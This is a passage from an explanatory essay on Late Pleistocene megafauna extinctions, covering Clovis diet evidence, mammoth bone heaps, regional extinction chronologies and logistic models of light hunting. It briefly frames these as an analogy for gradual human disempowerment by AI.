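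The 83–88% figure depends heavily on how the animals are weighted. If a mammoth yields 2,000 kg of food and a rabbit yields one, a single mammoth counts as much as 2,000 rabbits. Big bones also survive better than small ones, and plant food usually leaves nothing. Potter and colleagues tested part of this by artificially raising the number of small animals, and the large ones still supplied far more of the food. That is good evidence that early Americans ate a lot of megafauna, but weaker evidence for such an exact figure. The researchers only speculate that this diet contributed to the extinctions, according to Popular Archaeology's *Early hunter-gatherers in the Americas likely targeted large prey such as mammoths*.

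Chemical evidence from one family is consistent with the bones. *Mammoth featured heavily in Western Clovis diet* (2024) analysed isotopes (heavier and lighter forms of the same element) in the remains of an 18-month-old Clovis child found in Montana. Because the child was probably still nursing, the isotopes reflect what the mother ate. Mammoth was her largest source of protein, followed by elk and then bison or camel, and small mammals were negligible. The Jerusalem Post gives mammoth's share as about 40%. The child is the only Clovis individual anyone has found, so nobody knows how typical the mother's diet was.

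Metin Eren and colleagues dispute that eating mammoths means people hunted them. In another 2026 paper they argue that archaeologists can't tell from Clovis tools beside mammoth bones whether people killed the animal or found it dead. They also question the chemical evidence. The child's bones contain a lot of heavy nitrogen, which builds up in meat-eaters, but Eren says no one could digest as much protein as that implies. Archaeology's *Did Clovis People Hunt Large Animals?* reports his suggestion that the mother ate maggots, which can contain a lot of heavy nitrogen.

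Popular Archaeology's *Were Clovis foragers in Late Pleistocene North America big-game hunters* reproduces a statement in which Eren draws a broad conclusion from this: if no single Clovis site proves that people killed a mammoth or mastodon, then overkill of those animals "is not supported either". This is a reasonable criticism of the kill sites, but the case from geography and timing never relied on them. Failing to prove a kill at each site also doesn't show that people rarely hunted.

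Some finds are also hard to explain as scavenging. *Late Pleistocene osseous projectile point from the Manis site, Washington* (Waters, Newell and colleagues, 2023) describes a bone spear point lodged in a mastodon's rib 13,900 years ago. People have little reason to spear a carcass. But the find is older than Clovis, so it can't show what Clovis people did. *Paleoamerican exploitation of extinct megafauna revealed through immunological blood residue* reports traces of blood from mammoths or their relatives on four Clovis tools from the Carolinas, but butchering an animal found dead would leave the same traces.

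The two camps have also argued about the weapons. Eren and colleagues questioned whether Clovis points could kill a mammoth. In a 2022 reply described by Texas State University, David Kilby and colleagues concluded that the points were made for hunting large animals and worked well.

### Mammoth bones in Europe and Siberia

In Eurasia, archaeologists have found heaps of bones from dozens or sometimes hundreds of mammoths. People may have brought the bones there, or the animals may have died there naturally. In *Paleogenomic sex inference of mammoth remains*, Moots, Larsdotter and colleagues (2026) used DNA to determine the sex of 521 woolly mammoths. A female has two X chromosomes and a male has one X and one Y, so the proportion of DNA fragments from each chromosome shows the animal's sex.

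Of the 521 mammoths, 421 were scattered finds from natural settings in Eurasia and North America, and about two-thirds of those were male. Young and adult male elephants often wander alone, and if male mammoths did the same, they would have been more likely to get caught in bogs and other natural traps where bones survive. The other 100 mammoths, 70 of them female, came from 11 bone heaps that people had probably made. Smithsonian magazine dates the heaps to between 20,000 and 30,000 years ago. A difference in sex ratio that large would almost never arise by chance (p = 3 × 10⁻¹¹).

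If the mammoths in the heaps had died in natural traps, most should have been male, and if rivers had gathered the bones of mammoths that died in ordinary ways, the sexes should have been about equal. A smaller sample from Hohle Fels, a German cave that people used, also has more females than males. *Ancient DNA from the Upper Paleolithic mammoth ivory of Hohle Fels, Germany* identified 11 females and four males, too few animals to rule out an even split.

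The sex ratio alone doesn't prove hunting. If mammoths lived like elephants, females and calves moved in herds along predictable routes. Moots and colleagues note that this would have made them easier to hunt, but would also have made their carcasses easier to find. Other evidence shows that people did hunt at some of these sites. Archaeologists found pieces of spear points embedded in mammoth bones at Kraków Spadzista in Poland and Mus-Khaya in Siberia.

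Hunting females does more harm to a population than hunting males, because the number of females limits the number of calves. But mammoths survived in Eurasia for more than 10,000 years after people made these heaps. The heaps are good evidence that people could kill mammoths and used them heavily, but much weaker evidence about what finally caused the extinction.

### How divided are the researchers?

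Svenning and colleagues say that most current work accepts that people played at least some part. Stewart and colleagues think this kind of summary depends too much on who writes it, so three of them read a sample of 360 papers published between 1959 and 2024 and recorded the main cause proposed in each. It was people in 82 papers (23%), climate in another 82 (23%), and a mixture in 71 (20%). They found no main cause proposed in about a third.

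Opinions differ sharply between fields. In ecology journals, 36% of papers blamed people and 17% climate. In journals of Quaternary science, which covers the geology and climate of the last 2.6 million years, 15% blamed people and 31% climate. Most archaeology papers (58%) named no main cause. Stewart and colleagues also found that researchers tend to cite others in their own field, which may have helped prolong the disagreement.

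Conclusions also varied by region. Studies of Australia and the Americas were split fairly evenly, while those of Eurasia and the Arctic most often attributed the losses to climate. Nearly all island studies and the great majority of global studies attributed them to people. Among papers that gave the cause as people, climate or a mixture, climate's share fell from 44% in 2010–2014 to 28% in recent years, while the share for mixed causes rose from 19% to 35%.

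A count of papers shows that specialists in a region are often less sure than researchers who compare the whole world. It can't settle who is right, because it gives careful and careless studies equal weight. Global studies can reveal patterns that can't be seen in any single region, but they rely on other people's fossil data, which sometimes contain errors, and about a third of Australia's extinct large species have no dates at all. Regional studies use better local evidence, but the climate was nearly always changing, so almost any local extinction will fall close in time to some climatic event.

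The losses are hard to explain without people, given where they occurred and that large animals had survived earlier ice ages. Climate probably influenced when and where many species declined, especially in the north. The blitzkrieg model has fared worst. Even Svenning and colleagues, who think people were the main cause, call it clearly inadequate, because people and large animals often lived on the same continent for thousands of years.

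### What this means for the AI comparison

The comparison with AI requires that most of the animals would have survived if people had never come. It doesn't require Martin's blitzkrieg, or even that people were the only cause. Cardini uses a similar test and points out that the losses could meet it even if climate also contributed.

If climate alone caused the continental losses, the comparison would lose its largest cases. It would have to rely on islands such as Madagascar and New Zealand, where few researchers doubt that people were responsible, and on the present state of surviving large animals. Russell's gorilla argument would be unaffected because it concerns living animals. If the extinctions required both people and a changing climate, the arrival of a more capable newcomer wasn't enough by itself, and anyone using the comparison would also have to ask what strains human institutions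 are already under when AI arrives. Even if people caused all the losses, the animals could have disappeared in centuries or over many thousands of years, and that difference matters most for choosing between sudden and gradual models of disempowerment.

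## How fast were the declines, region by region?

New Zealand's moa died out about two centuries after people arrived. On the continents, some large animals survived for thousands of years after people came, and in northern Eurasia for tens of thousands. Part of the contrast comes from comparing areas of different sizes, because animals can vanish from a valley in a few generations and still survive elsewhere on the continent for thousands of years.

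### New Zealand's moa

Moa were nine species of flightless, plant-eating birds, weighing between 20 and 250 kg. *A high-precision chronology for the rapid extinction of New Zealand moa* (Perry, Wheeler and colleagues, 2014) uses 111 radiocarbon dates on moa remains, selected from 653 because they were recent, precise and reliable enough. It dates the arrival of people using the droppings of Pacific rats and seeds the rats had gnawed. The rats came with the settlers, so their traces show that people had arrived even where no early campsite survives.

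The team then estimated when each series of dates really began or ended, allowing for remains nobody has found. They repeated the calculation 2,500 times, varying each date within its margin of error. They estimated settlement at about 1231 and extinction at about 1440 with one method, and about 1235 and 1445 with another. The gap is about 210 years by either method, with a range of 141 to 346 years by the first and 158 to 286 by the second. Earlier estimates ranged from about 100 to 500 years.

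Most of the remaining uncertainty is about when people settled. By the first method, the range for the settlement date is 195 years wide, while the range for the birds' extinction is 55. *Vital evidence*, a study of radiocarbon dating in New Zealand, puts settlement in the mid to late thirteenth century, which would make the gap between settlement and extinction even shorter.

At two South Island sites about 550 km apart, moa disappeared within roughly 13 years of each other, and the smallest species lasted no longer than the largest. According to Landcare Research's *New study reveals timing for rapid and widespread extinction* (2014), hunters made moa critically endangered in less than 150 years, and a few small populations survived in remote mountains for another 50. But only four of the 111 dates come from the North Island, so the evidence that moa vanished everywhere at once comes mostly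 from the South Island. Tomlinson, Lomolino and colleagues simulated the declines of six species in *Ecological dynamics of moa extinctions reveal convergent refugia*. They found that the timing differed between species, although all six probably survived longest in cold, mountainous country that people seldom used.

*Extinct New Zealand megafauna were not in decline before human colonization* (2014) combined radiocarbon dates with ancient DNA from 281 moa, most of which had lived in the last 4,000 years, and found no sign that their population was declining before people arrived.

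### Australia and New Guinea

In Australia, the arrival of people and most of the extinctions date to near or beyond the limit of radiocarbon dating. In *Climate change not to blame for late Quaternary megafauna extinctions in Australia*, Saltré, Rodríguez-Rey and colleagues (2016) graded the available dates for quality and used the best ones to estimate when each of 16 genera died out. The losses peaked about 42,100 years ago, with the middle half of the estimates falling between 48,100 and 36,700 years ago. They estimated that people arrived about 55,600 years ago, so people and these animals overlapped for about 13,500 years before the peak (range 7,300 to 19,000).

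If Saltré and colleagues had not corrected for missing fossils, and had treated the youngest fossil of each genus as its last member, the peak would have come at 50,800 years ago and the overlap would have shrunk to less than 5,000 years. Some papers still use an older and faster chronology. *Collagen fingerprinting and sequence analysis provides a molecular phylogeny*, for example, repeats the estimate that Australia had lost nearly 90% of its land species over 44 kg by about 46,000 years ago.

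The length of the overlap also depends on when people arrived. If they arrived on the early date that Gandini and colleagues favour, about 18,000 years passed before the losses peaked, compared with 5,000 to 9,000 on the rival chronology. Shipton notes a possible way to reconcile the two. The early occupants of Madjedbebe, a site in northern Australia, may have belonged to a population that died out, apart from contributing perhaps 4% of the ancestry of modern Papuans. Traces of people become widespread only from about 46,000 years ago. If this explanation is right, the animals lived alongside very few people for a long time, and the losses peaked about 4,000 years after people became common.

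A lake core from Lynch's Crater, in north-eastern Queensland, fits a late and fairly sudden collapse. Susan Rule and colleagues reported in 2012 that dung-fungus spores there fell sharply about 41,000 years ago. In *Extinction of eastern Sahul megafauna coincides with sustained environmental deterioration* (2020), Hocknull, Lewis and colleagues doubt that this drop dates an extinction, because nobody has established how closely the fungus tracked Australia's extinct marsupials.

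Hocknull, Gilbert Price and colleagues are among those who argue that people and large animals overlapped for a long time without a continent-wide collapse. Stephen Wroe and colleagues argued in 2013 that only a minority of the extinct species had fossils showing they were still in Australia when people arrived. In 2017 Michael Westaway and colleagues reported that the giant marsupial *Zygomaturus* was still alive at the Willandra Lakes, in south-eastern Australia, between about 36,000 and 33,000 years ago. They calculated that people and large animals had shared the area for at least 17,000 years, though Hocknull's team rated the *Zygomaturus* date below the top grade for reliability.

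At South Walker Creek, in Queensland, the Hocknull team found 13 extinct species, including the largest known kangaroo, at about 274 kg. The youngest deposit there is about 40,100 years old, give or take 1,700. The team also compared the youngest reliable fossils from across Australia and concluded that the animals vanished first from the interior around Lake Eyre, after 48,000 years ago, then from the Murray–Darling basin to its south-east, and only after about 41,000 years ago from the edges of the continent. Each region seems to have lost its animals as its rivers and lakes were drying. People probably entered from the north and may have spread along the coasts first, so if they had wiped out the animals as they went, the animals should have vanished from the edges before the interior.

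South Walker Creek shows that some of the earlier estimates were wrong. Saltré and colleagues estimated that the tapir-like marsupial *Palorchestes* died out more than 50,000 years ago, but it was living in Queensland about 10,000 years later. A statistical correction can't allow for animals in places where nobody has found datable bones, and more than three-quarters of Australia and New Guinea has no reliably dated large animals from between 57,000 and 29,000 years ago. But the same gap undermines the inland-to-coast sequence, which relies on the youngest known bone from each region. A single new site could reverse it. South Walker Creek's age also falls within the range Saltré and colleagues gave for the peak.

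Both sides therefore agree that people and large animals shared the landmass for thousands of years. They disagree about whether the animals disappeared from each district soon after people reached it, and few districts have good dates for both events. The oldest known archaeological site near South Walker Creek is about 19,000 years old, which could mean that people came late or that archaeologists haven't found their earlier camps. *Climate-human interaction associated with southeast Australian megafauna extinction patterns* divided the region into squares about 100 km across, estimated both dates for each, and concluded that climate and people had acted together.

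The order in which species died out does little to show what killed them. In *Relative demographic susceptibility does not explain the extinction chronology of Sahul's megafauna* (2021), Bradshaw, Johnson and colleagues simulated 13 extinct species and 8 surviving ones under various pressures, such as fewer births, deaths of the young and hunting. If hunters had killed whatever they met, the most vulnerable species should have gone first, but the known dates don't show that order. Five of the eight survivors were at least as vulnerable as most of the extinct species. Perhaps hunters preferred certain prey, or some animals were better at escaping. Bradshaw and colleagues also allow that the dates may be too poor to reveal the true order.

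### The cut kangaroo bone

Butchered bones could show when people in Australia were hunting these animals, but the best-known candidate is no longer good evidence of butchery. It is the shin bone of an extinct kangaroo from Mammoth Cave, in Western Australia. In 1980, Michael Archer and colleagues attributed a deep cut in it to people working on fresh bone. Archer changed his mind after scanning it. Archer, Akerman and colleagues (2025), in *Australia's First Peoples*, found at least nine long cracks that had formed as the bone dried out. Within the cut, a short crack runs crosswise between two of the long cracks and stops at each, so it formed after them. The blow that made the cut probably caused the short crack, so the bone was already dry and probably a fossil when it was struck. Someone may have been trying to free it from the cave deposit.

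The team also rejected or questioned three other claims: a marked tooth, some burnt eggshell and a piece of *Diprotodon* bone from a rock shelter. They concluded that there is no hard evidence that people killed or butchered any of Australia's extinct large animals, but added that this doesn't mean it never happened. Researchers can therefore measure the time from human arrival to extinction, but not from the first hunting to extinction.

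### North America

Estimates of when people reached North America differ by almost ten thousand years. In 2021 Matthew Bennett and colleagues reported human footprints 23,000 to 21,000 years old at White Sands, New Mexico. Archaeologists who doubt those dates usually put the first arrivals at around 16,000 to 14,000 years ago. The spear point in the mastodon rib from Washington State shows that hunters had arrived by 13,900 years ago.

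In several records that Svenning and colleagues cite, dung-fungus spores dropped between about 14,000 and 13,000 years ago, before the Younger Dryas. Growth layers in mastodon tusks show that the animals matured at progressively younger ages over roughly the last thousand years before they disappeared. Hungry animals usually mature later, so food shortage is an unlikely cause. Hunting is more likely, since heavily hunted populations today often breed younger.

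In 2009, Tyler Faith and Todd Surovell examined the youngest dates for North America's lost mammals. Of 35 genera, 16 have youngest dates between about 13,800 and 11,400 years ago. The other 19 are so rare as fossils that they could have vanished in the same period or thousands of years earlier. Judging by the fossils alone, at least some of the losses could have come within two or three thousand years of people's arrival, or ten thousand years or more after it if the White Sands dates are right.

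Large animals took longer to disappear in the far north. In the Yukon, mammoths and wild horses seem to have survived until some time between 7,000 and 5,000 years ago, at least 7,500 years after the steep decline in the sediment DNA ended. Some of the late DNA could have come from old carcasses, however. People may already have been in the Yukon when the decline began. Cut-marked bones from the Yukon's Bluefish Caves may be 24,000 years old, but many archaeologists doubt that people were there so early.

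### South America

Large animals disappeared at very different times in different parts of South America. At a site 3,000 m up in the Peruvian Andes, counts of dung-fungus spores fell between 16,800 and 15,800 years ago. At another Peruvian site, 1,000 m higher, they fell between 13,000 and 12,300 years ago, and in south-eastern Brazil they fell from about 15,000 to 11,000 years ago. These local declines lasted between about 700 and 4,000 years. The earliest may have begun before people arrived, since many archaeologists put the first South Americans no earlier than about 16,000 years ago.

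Svenning and colleagues report that sites where people killed large animals span about 10,000 years. Hunters who exterminated their prey on contact could not have left kill sites for that long. The same paper lists an elephant relative, a ground sloth and a giant armadillo among the species that survived into the Holocene, the last of which disappeared as late as 7,000 to 5,000 years ago.

But some of the youngest dates have turned out to be too young. Campo Laborde, on the Argentine plains, has a nearly complete giant ground sloth with cut marks, which archaeologists once thought was less than 10,000 years old. In 2019 Gustavo Politis and colleagues cleaned the bone more thoroughly and got an age of about 12,600 years. If other late dates are also too young, South America's kill sites span less than 10,000 years, though probably still thousands.

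Cut marks also don't always mean regular hunting. *Smilodon sabertooth bite marks, new perspectives on prey-predator models* compared Campo Laborde and other early human sites in the region with a nearby collection of bones chewed by sabre-toothed cats. People had left marks on only one or two animals each of giant sloths, horses and members of the camel family, and had probably gathered some of the loose bones for fuel. The cats had fed on a wider range of very large plant-eaters. The comparison covers a small area, so it doesn't contradict evidence from other sites that early South Americans ate mostly large animals, but it suggests people hunted much harder in some places than in others.

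### Northern Eurasia

People were hunting mammoths in northern Siberia by about 45,000 years ago, and the extinctions that followed stretched over most of the time since. Japan lost its large animals between 25,000 and 16,000 years ago. According to a review of Siberian radiocarbon dates described in *Micro Methods for Megafauna*, the woolly rhinoceros and the bison died out around 11,000 to 9,700 years ago, while mammoths, horses and musk oxen lived on for thousands of years more. The wild aurochs survived in Poland until 1627.

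The last mammoths known from bones lived on Wrangel Island, off north-eastern Siberia, which rising seas cut off about 10,000 years ago. In 2024 Marianne Dehasque and colleagues used ancient genomes to reconstruct the island population's history. It began with at most eight breeding animals, grew to 200 or 300 within about 20 generations, and then stayed stable for some 6,000 years. The mammoths were inbred and slowly accumulated harmful mutations, but the genomes show no long decline before extinction. They died out quickly about 4,000 years ago, from a cause nobody has identified.

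The oldest known traces of people on Wrangel are a few centuries younger than the last mammoths, but so few sites are known that people may have arrived earlier. But the last few hundred mammoths may have died from a different cause than the one that removed the species from the rest of Eurasia. A last survival date can also be very misleading about a decline, since mammoths had lost almost all of their range long before the Wrangel population died out.

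### Africa and southern Asia

Losses were fairly mild in both Africa and southern Asia. Africa has no arrival date to measure from, because *Homo sapiens* evolved there. Its giant buffalo survived into the Holocene before disappearing. Southern Asia still lost two elephant relatives, a hippopotamus, a wild horse, a giant tapir and several kinds of orangutan.

Australia, at the other extreme, lost every land species of 50 kg or more. One explanation for the regional differences is that African and Asian animals had time to adapt as human hunters slowly improved, while animals elsewhere had no experience of humans when skilled hunters arrived. Another is that Africa's recent losses were mild because its most vulnerable species were already gone. Its sabre-toothed cats had died out by about 800,000 years ago, and the variety of its very large plant-eaters had been shrinking since around the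 same time or earlier.

Giant tortoises, which are slow and easy to catch, fit that second explanation well. The largest ones disappeared first from Africa, soon afterwards from mainland Eurasia, later from Australia and the Americas, and last from remote islands. This is roughly the order in which humans of any species arrived. The case is weaker for mammals, because some researchers attribute Africa's early losses to climate. Diseases and parasites that had evolved alongside humans may also have kept human numbers down in Africa and southern Asia.

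The milder losses there are also continuing. In China, elephants, rhinoceroses and tigers have lost much of their range in the last few thousand years, and a native water buffalo species has died out.

### Islands people reached early

On islands that people reached during the ice ages, animals often survived long after people arrived, unlike in New Zealand. An earlier kind of toolmaking human lived on Flores, in Indonesia, at least a million years ago, and a dwarf relative of the elephant called *Stegodon* lived alongside these humans until about 50,000 years ago. *Homo sapiens* had settled Timor by about 44,000 years ago, yet its giant rats survived until the last few thousand years. In 2021 Julien Louys and colleagues reviewed all the islands with known human occupation in the Pleistocene (the period before the Holocene) and found no general link between first human arrival and extinction.

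Islands settled later lost more of their large animals after people arrived. In the Caribbean, ground sloths on the Antilles outlived their mainland relatives by thousands of years but disappeared around 4,000 years ago, after people arrived. Madagascar and New Zealand lost their giant birds later still. Louys and colleagues attribute the difference between earlier and later islands to larger human populations, new technology and different ways of life. However, the fossil record of the islands settled earlier is sparse, so some losses close to human arrival may have gone unnoticed.

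### The regions compared

Each lag in the table runs from the arrival of people to the last survivors. For Australia, this is longer than the 13,500 years from arrival to the peak of the losses. Nobody can observe the generation length of an extinct animal, so the last column uses living ones as a guide, with a generation of roughly 10 years for a wild horse or bison and roughly 25 for an elephant. The low end of its range is the shortest lag divided by 25, and the high end is the longest lag divided by 10. Dates are in years before the present unless marked AD.

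| Region | People arrive | First measured decline | Last survivors | Lag in years | Lag in generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | AD 1096–1291, probably about 1235 | After settlement | AD 1418–1473, probably about 1440 | 141–346, probably about 210 | 6–35 |
| Australia and New Guinea | 65,000–47,000 | About 41,000 (disputed) | 40,000–33,000 | 7,000–32,000 | 280–3,200 |
| North America | 23,000–14,000 | 21,000–14,500 in the Yukon; 14,000–13,000 farther south | About 11,400 from bones; 7,000–5,000 from DNA | 2,600–18,000 | 100–1,800 |
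| South America | 16,000–13,000 | 16,800–11,000, depending on the site | About 11,000, or 7,000–5,000 if the late dates are right | 2,000–11,000 | 80–1,100 |
| Northern Eurasia | 48,000–40,000 | Not securely dated | About 4,000 (Wrangel mammoths) | 36,000–44,000 | 1,400–4,400 |
| Africa and southern Asia | No single arrival | About 800,000 or earlier in Africa | Some lost within the last 10,000 | Cannot be defined | Cannot be defined |
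| Flores | At least 1 million (earlier humans) | Not known | About 50,000 (*Stegodon*) | About 950,000 or more | 38,000 or more |

Australia lost a larger share of its big animals than any other continent, but the loss was probably slow, taking many thousands of years. The estimated ranges for the lag between human arrival and extinction are also very wide. In the Americas, the longest possible lag is more than five times the shortest, mostly because researchers disagree about when people arrived and whether to trust the latest-dated signs of the animals' survival.

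### Why the blitzkrieg model fails

New Zealand, where the extinctions came within a few centuries of human arrival, fits Martin's blitzkrieg model well. No continent does, because the shortest continental lag in the table is about 2,000 years.

The model can still be right about particular places. Svenning and colleagues accept that large animals declined quickly and permanently in many localities. If hunters killed off the large animals in each valley within 200 years of settling it, but took 5,000 years to settle every valley, the animals would have survived somewhere on the continent for about 5,000 years. Remote or difficult country would make the process take longer, as New Zealand's mountains did on a small scale.

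That is only part of the explanation, because people and large animals also shared some districts for a long time. Svenning and colleagues think human pressure should usually cause slow extinctions. The first settlers were few, and their descendants became more numerous and better equipped. In the Levant, hunters killed large numbers of wild grazing animals during the Holocene, and the herds gradually shrank until they were almost gone. The aurochs lived alongside people in Europe for more than 40,000 years before people drove it to extinction.

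Svenning and colleagues blame people for the extinctions but reject the blitzkrieg model. They can hold both views because their case against people does not depend on speed, and would be the same whether the losses took 300 years or 10,000.

A hypothesis that allows declines to take either 200 years or 40,000 is hard to test by speed alone. But Svenning and colleagues also make the testable claim that, where no earlier humans had lived, every well-dated extinction came around the time *Homo sapiens* arrived or afterwards. A species that had clearly disappeared from the Americas or Australia before people arrived would count against this claim. The early declines in the Yukon and the Andes come closest, but in both places some of the animals were still alive when people arrived.

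## How can light hunting wipe out a large animal?

People could have wiped out large animals while killing only a few each year. Very large species breed so slowly that a few extra deaths can push total deaths above births, and even a decline of 1% a year will drive a species extinct if it continues long enough. Such light hunting would leave few kill sites.

### Slow breeding

An elephant is pregnant for about 22 months, and she usually has her first calf in her early teens and another every four or five years. Suppose a female mammoth lived the same way and bore eight calves, five of which died before they could breed. The three survivors would more than replace her and her mate. If hunters killed one of the three before it bred, the population would stop growing, and two such kills per mother in about 30 years would make it shrink.

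Johnson (2002), in *Determinants of loss of mammal species during the Late Quaternary ‘megafauna’ extinctions*, tested whether size itself or slow breeding put species at risk. The study compared extinct and surviving species in nine groups of mammals, including kangaroos, cats and deer. The weight above which a species was more likely than not to die out ranged from 8 kg in lemurs to 386 kg in the cattle and antelope family. But the breeding rate below which a species was more likely than not to die out was close to one young per female per year in every group (0.98 on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.81 to 1.16). Size did not help explain the losses beyond its link with slow breeding.

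Johnson estimated how fast extinct species bred from their weight and from the breeding rates of living relatives, so the test depends on the accuracy of those estimates. It also leaves out groups that vanished completely from the regions studied, such as the mammoths, although these almost certainly bred slowly too.

Some slow breeders survived. Johnson found 29 living species below the danger line, and most of them live in trees or dense cover, where people who hunt by sight would rarely meet them. Only three lacked the protection of trees, dense cover, darkness or extreme cold: the short-beaked echidna, a small spiny egg-layer, and the American and European bison, which hunters nearly exterminated in recent times.

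### Killing a fixed share

Ecologists often describe a population with the logistic model. Growth is fastest, relative to the number of animals, when the population is sparse, and it stops when the habitat is full. With hunting added, the yearly change in the number of animals N is

rN(1 − N/K) − hN

K is the carrying capacity, the number of animals the habitat can support. The maximum growth rate is r, and h is the share of animals that hunters kill each year. If h is smaller than r, the population settles at K(1 − h/r). For example, if r is 4% and h is 3%, it settles at a quarter of the carrying capacity. If h exceeds r, the population dies out.

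A growth rate of 4% is not especially low for a very large animal. In *Climate Change, Humans, and the Extinction of the Woolly Mammoth*, Nogués-Bravo, Rodríguez and colleagues (2008) assumed that killing 2.7% of the population each year would wipe out even vigorous mammoth populations.

If r is 4% and h is 5%, a sparse population shrinks by about 1% a year. At the end of a 30-year working life, a hunter would find about three mammoths for every four there had been at the start. The hunter could easily attribute the loss to a run of bad winters or to herds moving elsewhere.

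### Killing a fixed number

Hunters who need a certain amount of meat may kill the same number of animals every year and search harder as the animals become scarce. The last term in the equation is then a constant, Q, instead of hN. The population grows fastest at half its carrying capacity, where it adds rK/4 animals a year. With a carrying capacity of 10,000 and r at 4%, that comes to 100 animals, the most hunters can take each year without eventually wiping out the population.

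If they take 90 a year from a full habitat, the population settles at about 6,600. If they take 110, it disappears in about 400 years. The equation can be rearranged to show how it gets there. The yearly change is

−(r/K)(N − K/2)² − (Q − rK/4)

The second part is the excess kill of 10 animals a year. The first part is zero when 5,000 animals are left, so the population then loses only 10 animals a year, or 0.2%. It falls faster the further it is from this halfway mark, in either direction. The table compares this with a fixed share of 5%, starting from a full habitat in both cases.

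| Stage of the decline | Hunters kill 5% a year | Hunters kill 110 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 animals to 7,500 | 6 years | 41 years |
| 7,500 to 2,500 | 41 years | 318 years |
| 2,500 to the last one | About 710 years | 41 years |

With a fixed kill, the population seems almost stable for three centuries and then collapses within one human lifetime. When 2,500 animals are left, natural growth adds only 75 a year, while hunters kill 110. When 1,000 are left, it adds 36, and the last 1,000 disappear in about 11 years. The longer hunters wait to reduce the kill, the larger the reduction must be. Cutting it to 100 a year would have stopped the decline at 5,000 animals, but at 2,500 it would no longer be enough.

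If hunters kill a fixed share of the animals, the population falls fastest at first, because a crowded population has hardly any more births than natural deaths. It halves in 18 years and then dwindles for centuries.

Real hunting probably fell between the two models. Hunters would be unlikely to keep killing 110 animals a year when only 200 remained, unless the survivors gathered at places such as waterholes. A remnant of 50 mammoths usually wouldn't last for the centuries that the fixed-share model implies, because a drought or disease could kill them all, and scattered animals may fail to find mates. The equations also leave out age, sex and geography, and hold the number of hunters and the carrying capacity constant.

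A changing climate would alter the carrying capacity, K, which is one way climate and hunting could have worked together. The largest sustainable kill is rK/4, so it falls in proportion to K. If the habitat in the example lost nine-tenths of its capacity, the limit would fall from 100 kills a year to 10, and hunters who kept killing 90 a year, which had done no lasting harm before, would soon wipe out the animals.

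Nogués-Bravo and colleagues made a calculation of this sort for Eurasian mammoths. They estimated that about 90% of the mammoths' range disappeared between 42,000 and 6,000 years ago as the climate changed. By the end of that period, wiping out a dense, healthy population would have required each person living among the remaining mammoths to kill one every three years. If the population was sparse and weakened, one kill per person every 200 years would have been enough. The estimates differ so much mainly because nobody knows how many mammoths lived in each square kilometre. The study shows that a smaller range made mammoths easier to exterminate, but it can't show how heavily people hunted them.

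### What the simulations found

In 2001 the palaeobiologist John Alroy published a simulation of hunting in North America at the end of the ice age. He assumed that the human population grew slowly, and that people hunted prey species at random and never put much effort into hunting. Without including any change in climate, the model correctly predicted survival or extinction for 32 of 41 prey species. It also roughly matched the observed length of time that people and the extinct species overlapped.

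That score is less impressive than it sounds. North America lost 72% of its large genera, and if the same share of Alroy's 41 species died out, predicting that all of them would die out would have been right for about 30. It is better evidence that such modest hunting was enough to cause so many extinctions.

Alroy says the losses took about 1,000 years, so long that people "didn't realize it until it was too late" (Gallessich, *Humans Hunted Mammals to Extinction in North America*, 2001, a university press release). His paper calls them "too gradual to be perceived by the people who unleashed it" (quoted in Wong, *Humans Drove Mammoths and Other Megafauna to Extinction*). But Nielsen's *Computer simulations of the extinction of megafauna* (2013) points out that Alroy's simulated herds stay level for about 500 years and then drop suddenly. People who lived through the drop would almost certainly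 have noticed it, even if their grandparents had seen no decline.

Surovell's model of a camel-sized animal follows the same pattern. In it, 100 settlers multiply and exterminate 100,000 prey in 514 years. The animals can increase by up to 14% a year, so the largest sustainable kill is 3,500 a year. Each person kills 0.75 animals a year, so hunting passes this limit when there are about 4,700 people. This happens roughly 450 years after the settlers arrive, when more than 60,000 animals are still alive, and all of them are gone about 65 years later.

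Johnson and the ecologist Barry Brook modelled an even lighter kind of hunting in *Selective hunting of juveniles as a cause of the imperceptible overkill* (2006). They assumed that people hunting *Diprotodon*, the largest known marsupial, killed only the young, which were presumably easier to catch. One or two kills a year for every ten people would have wiped out the species within centuries. The result held when the remaining animals bred or survived better as their numbers fell, and when hunting became less efficient as they grew scarce. They concluded that the losses would look instantaneous in the fossil record but would have been "all but imperceptible" to anyone alive at the time.

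Killing young animals needs no sophisticated weapons and leaves no heaps of adult bones. This would help explain why Australia has no known kill sites. But it also makes the idea hard to test, because we would also expect to find no kill sites if people had hardly hunted *Diprotodon* at all.

New Zealand shows that a very small human population can wipe out a large animal. Holdaway and colleagues (2014), in *An extremely low-density human population exterminated New Zealand moa*, estimated that the country had no more than 2,000 people when moa disappeared from the habitable parts of the eastern South Island, or about one person per 100 square kilometres, roughly the area of Paris. They estimated that the extinction took less than 150 years from settlement, compared with about two centuries in the chronology based on rat traces.

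The team calculated the figure of 2,000 from the probable number of founders, which they took from genetic evidence. The settlers also destroyed moa habitat, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of hunting. But it does refute the objection that prehistoric people were too thinly spread to exterminate anything.

### Why the hunters did not run out first

A predator that lives on one kind of prey usually can't wipe out its prey, because as the prey becomes scarce, the predator starves, has fewer young or moves away, and the prey can recover. People largely escape this check because they can eat many other things. In Surovell's model, the number of people doesn't depend on the prey, because Surovell assumes that people switch to other food.

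Suppose people live mainly on deer, fish and roots, and kill a mammoth whenever they come across one. As mammoths become rarer, people meet fewer of them, so the share they kill each year stays roughly constant. But that share rises with the number of people. If 1,000 people kill 2.5% of the mammoths each year, 2,000 people will kill 5%. With r at 4%, the mammoths can withstand the first rate but not the second. Deer and roots alone may have fed the extra thousand people, and nobody needs to have hunted mammoths any harder than before.

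This would also explain why the most hunted species is not always the one that disappears. Prates and Perez (2021), in *Late Pleistocene South American megafaunal extinctions associated with rise of Fishtail points*, note that early South Americans probably hunted the guanaco, a wild relative of the llama, more than any other animal. It survived, while many giant species that show little sign of being hunted died out. A female guanaco can have a calf nearly every year, so guanacos could replace losses that a slower-breeding species could not. They could also keep feeding the people who occasionally killed a ground sloth.

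Prates and Perez also found that people seem to have lived alongside South America's large animals for about 2,500 years before the animals began to decline, around 12,900 years ago, when hunters with Fishtail points appeared. They suggest that the earlier people were few and ate a wide range of foods. Under the harvest model, such people would do little visible harm, and the animals would decline steeply once the kill passed their limit. But the dung-fungus counts from Peru and Brazil fell before then in some places, so the delay may not hold for the whole continent.

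North America may be a harder case. If the first Americans got more than 80% of their food from very large plant-eaters, as the July 2026 study of their diets concluded, they had to change their way of life as those animals disappeared. They evidently did, since people remained on the continent and multiplied.

### Naive prey

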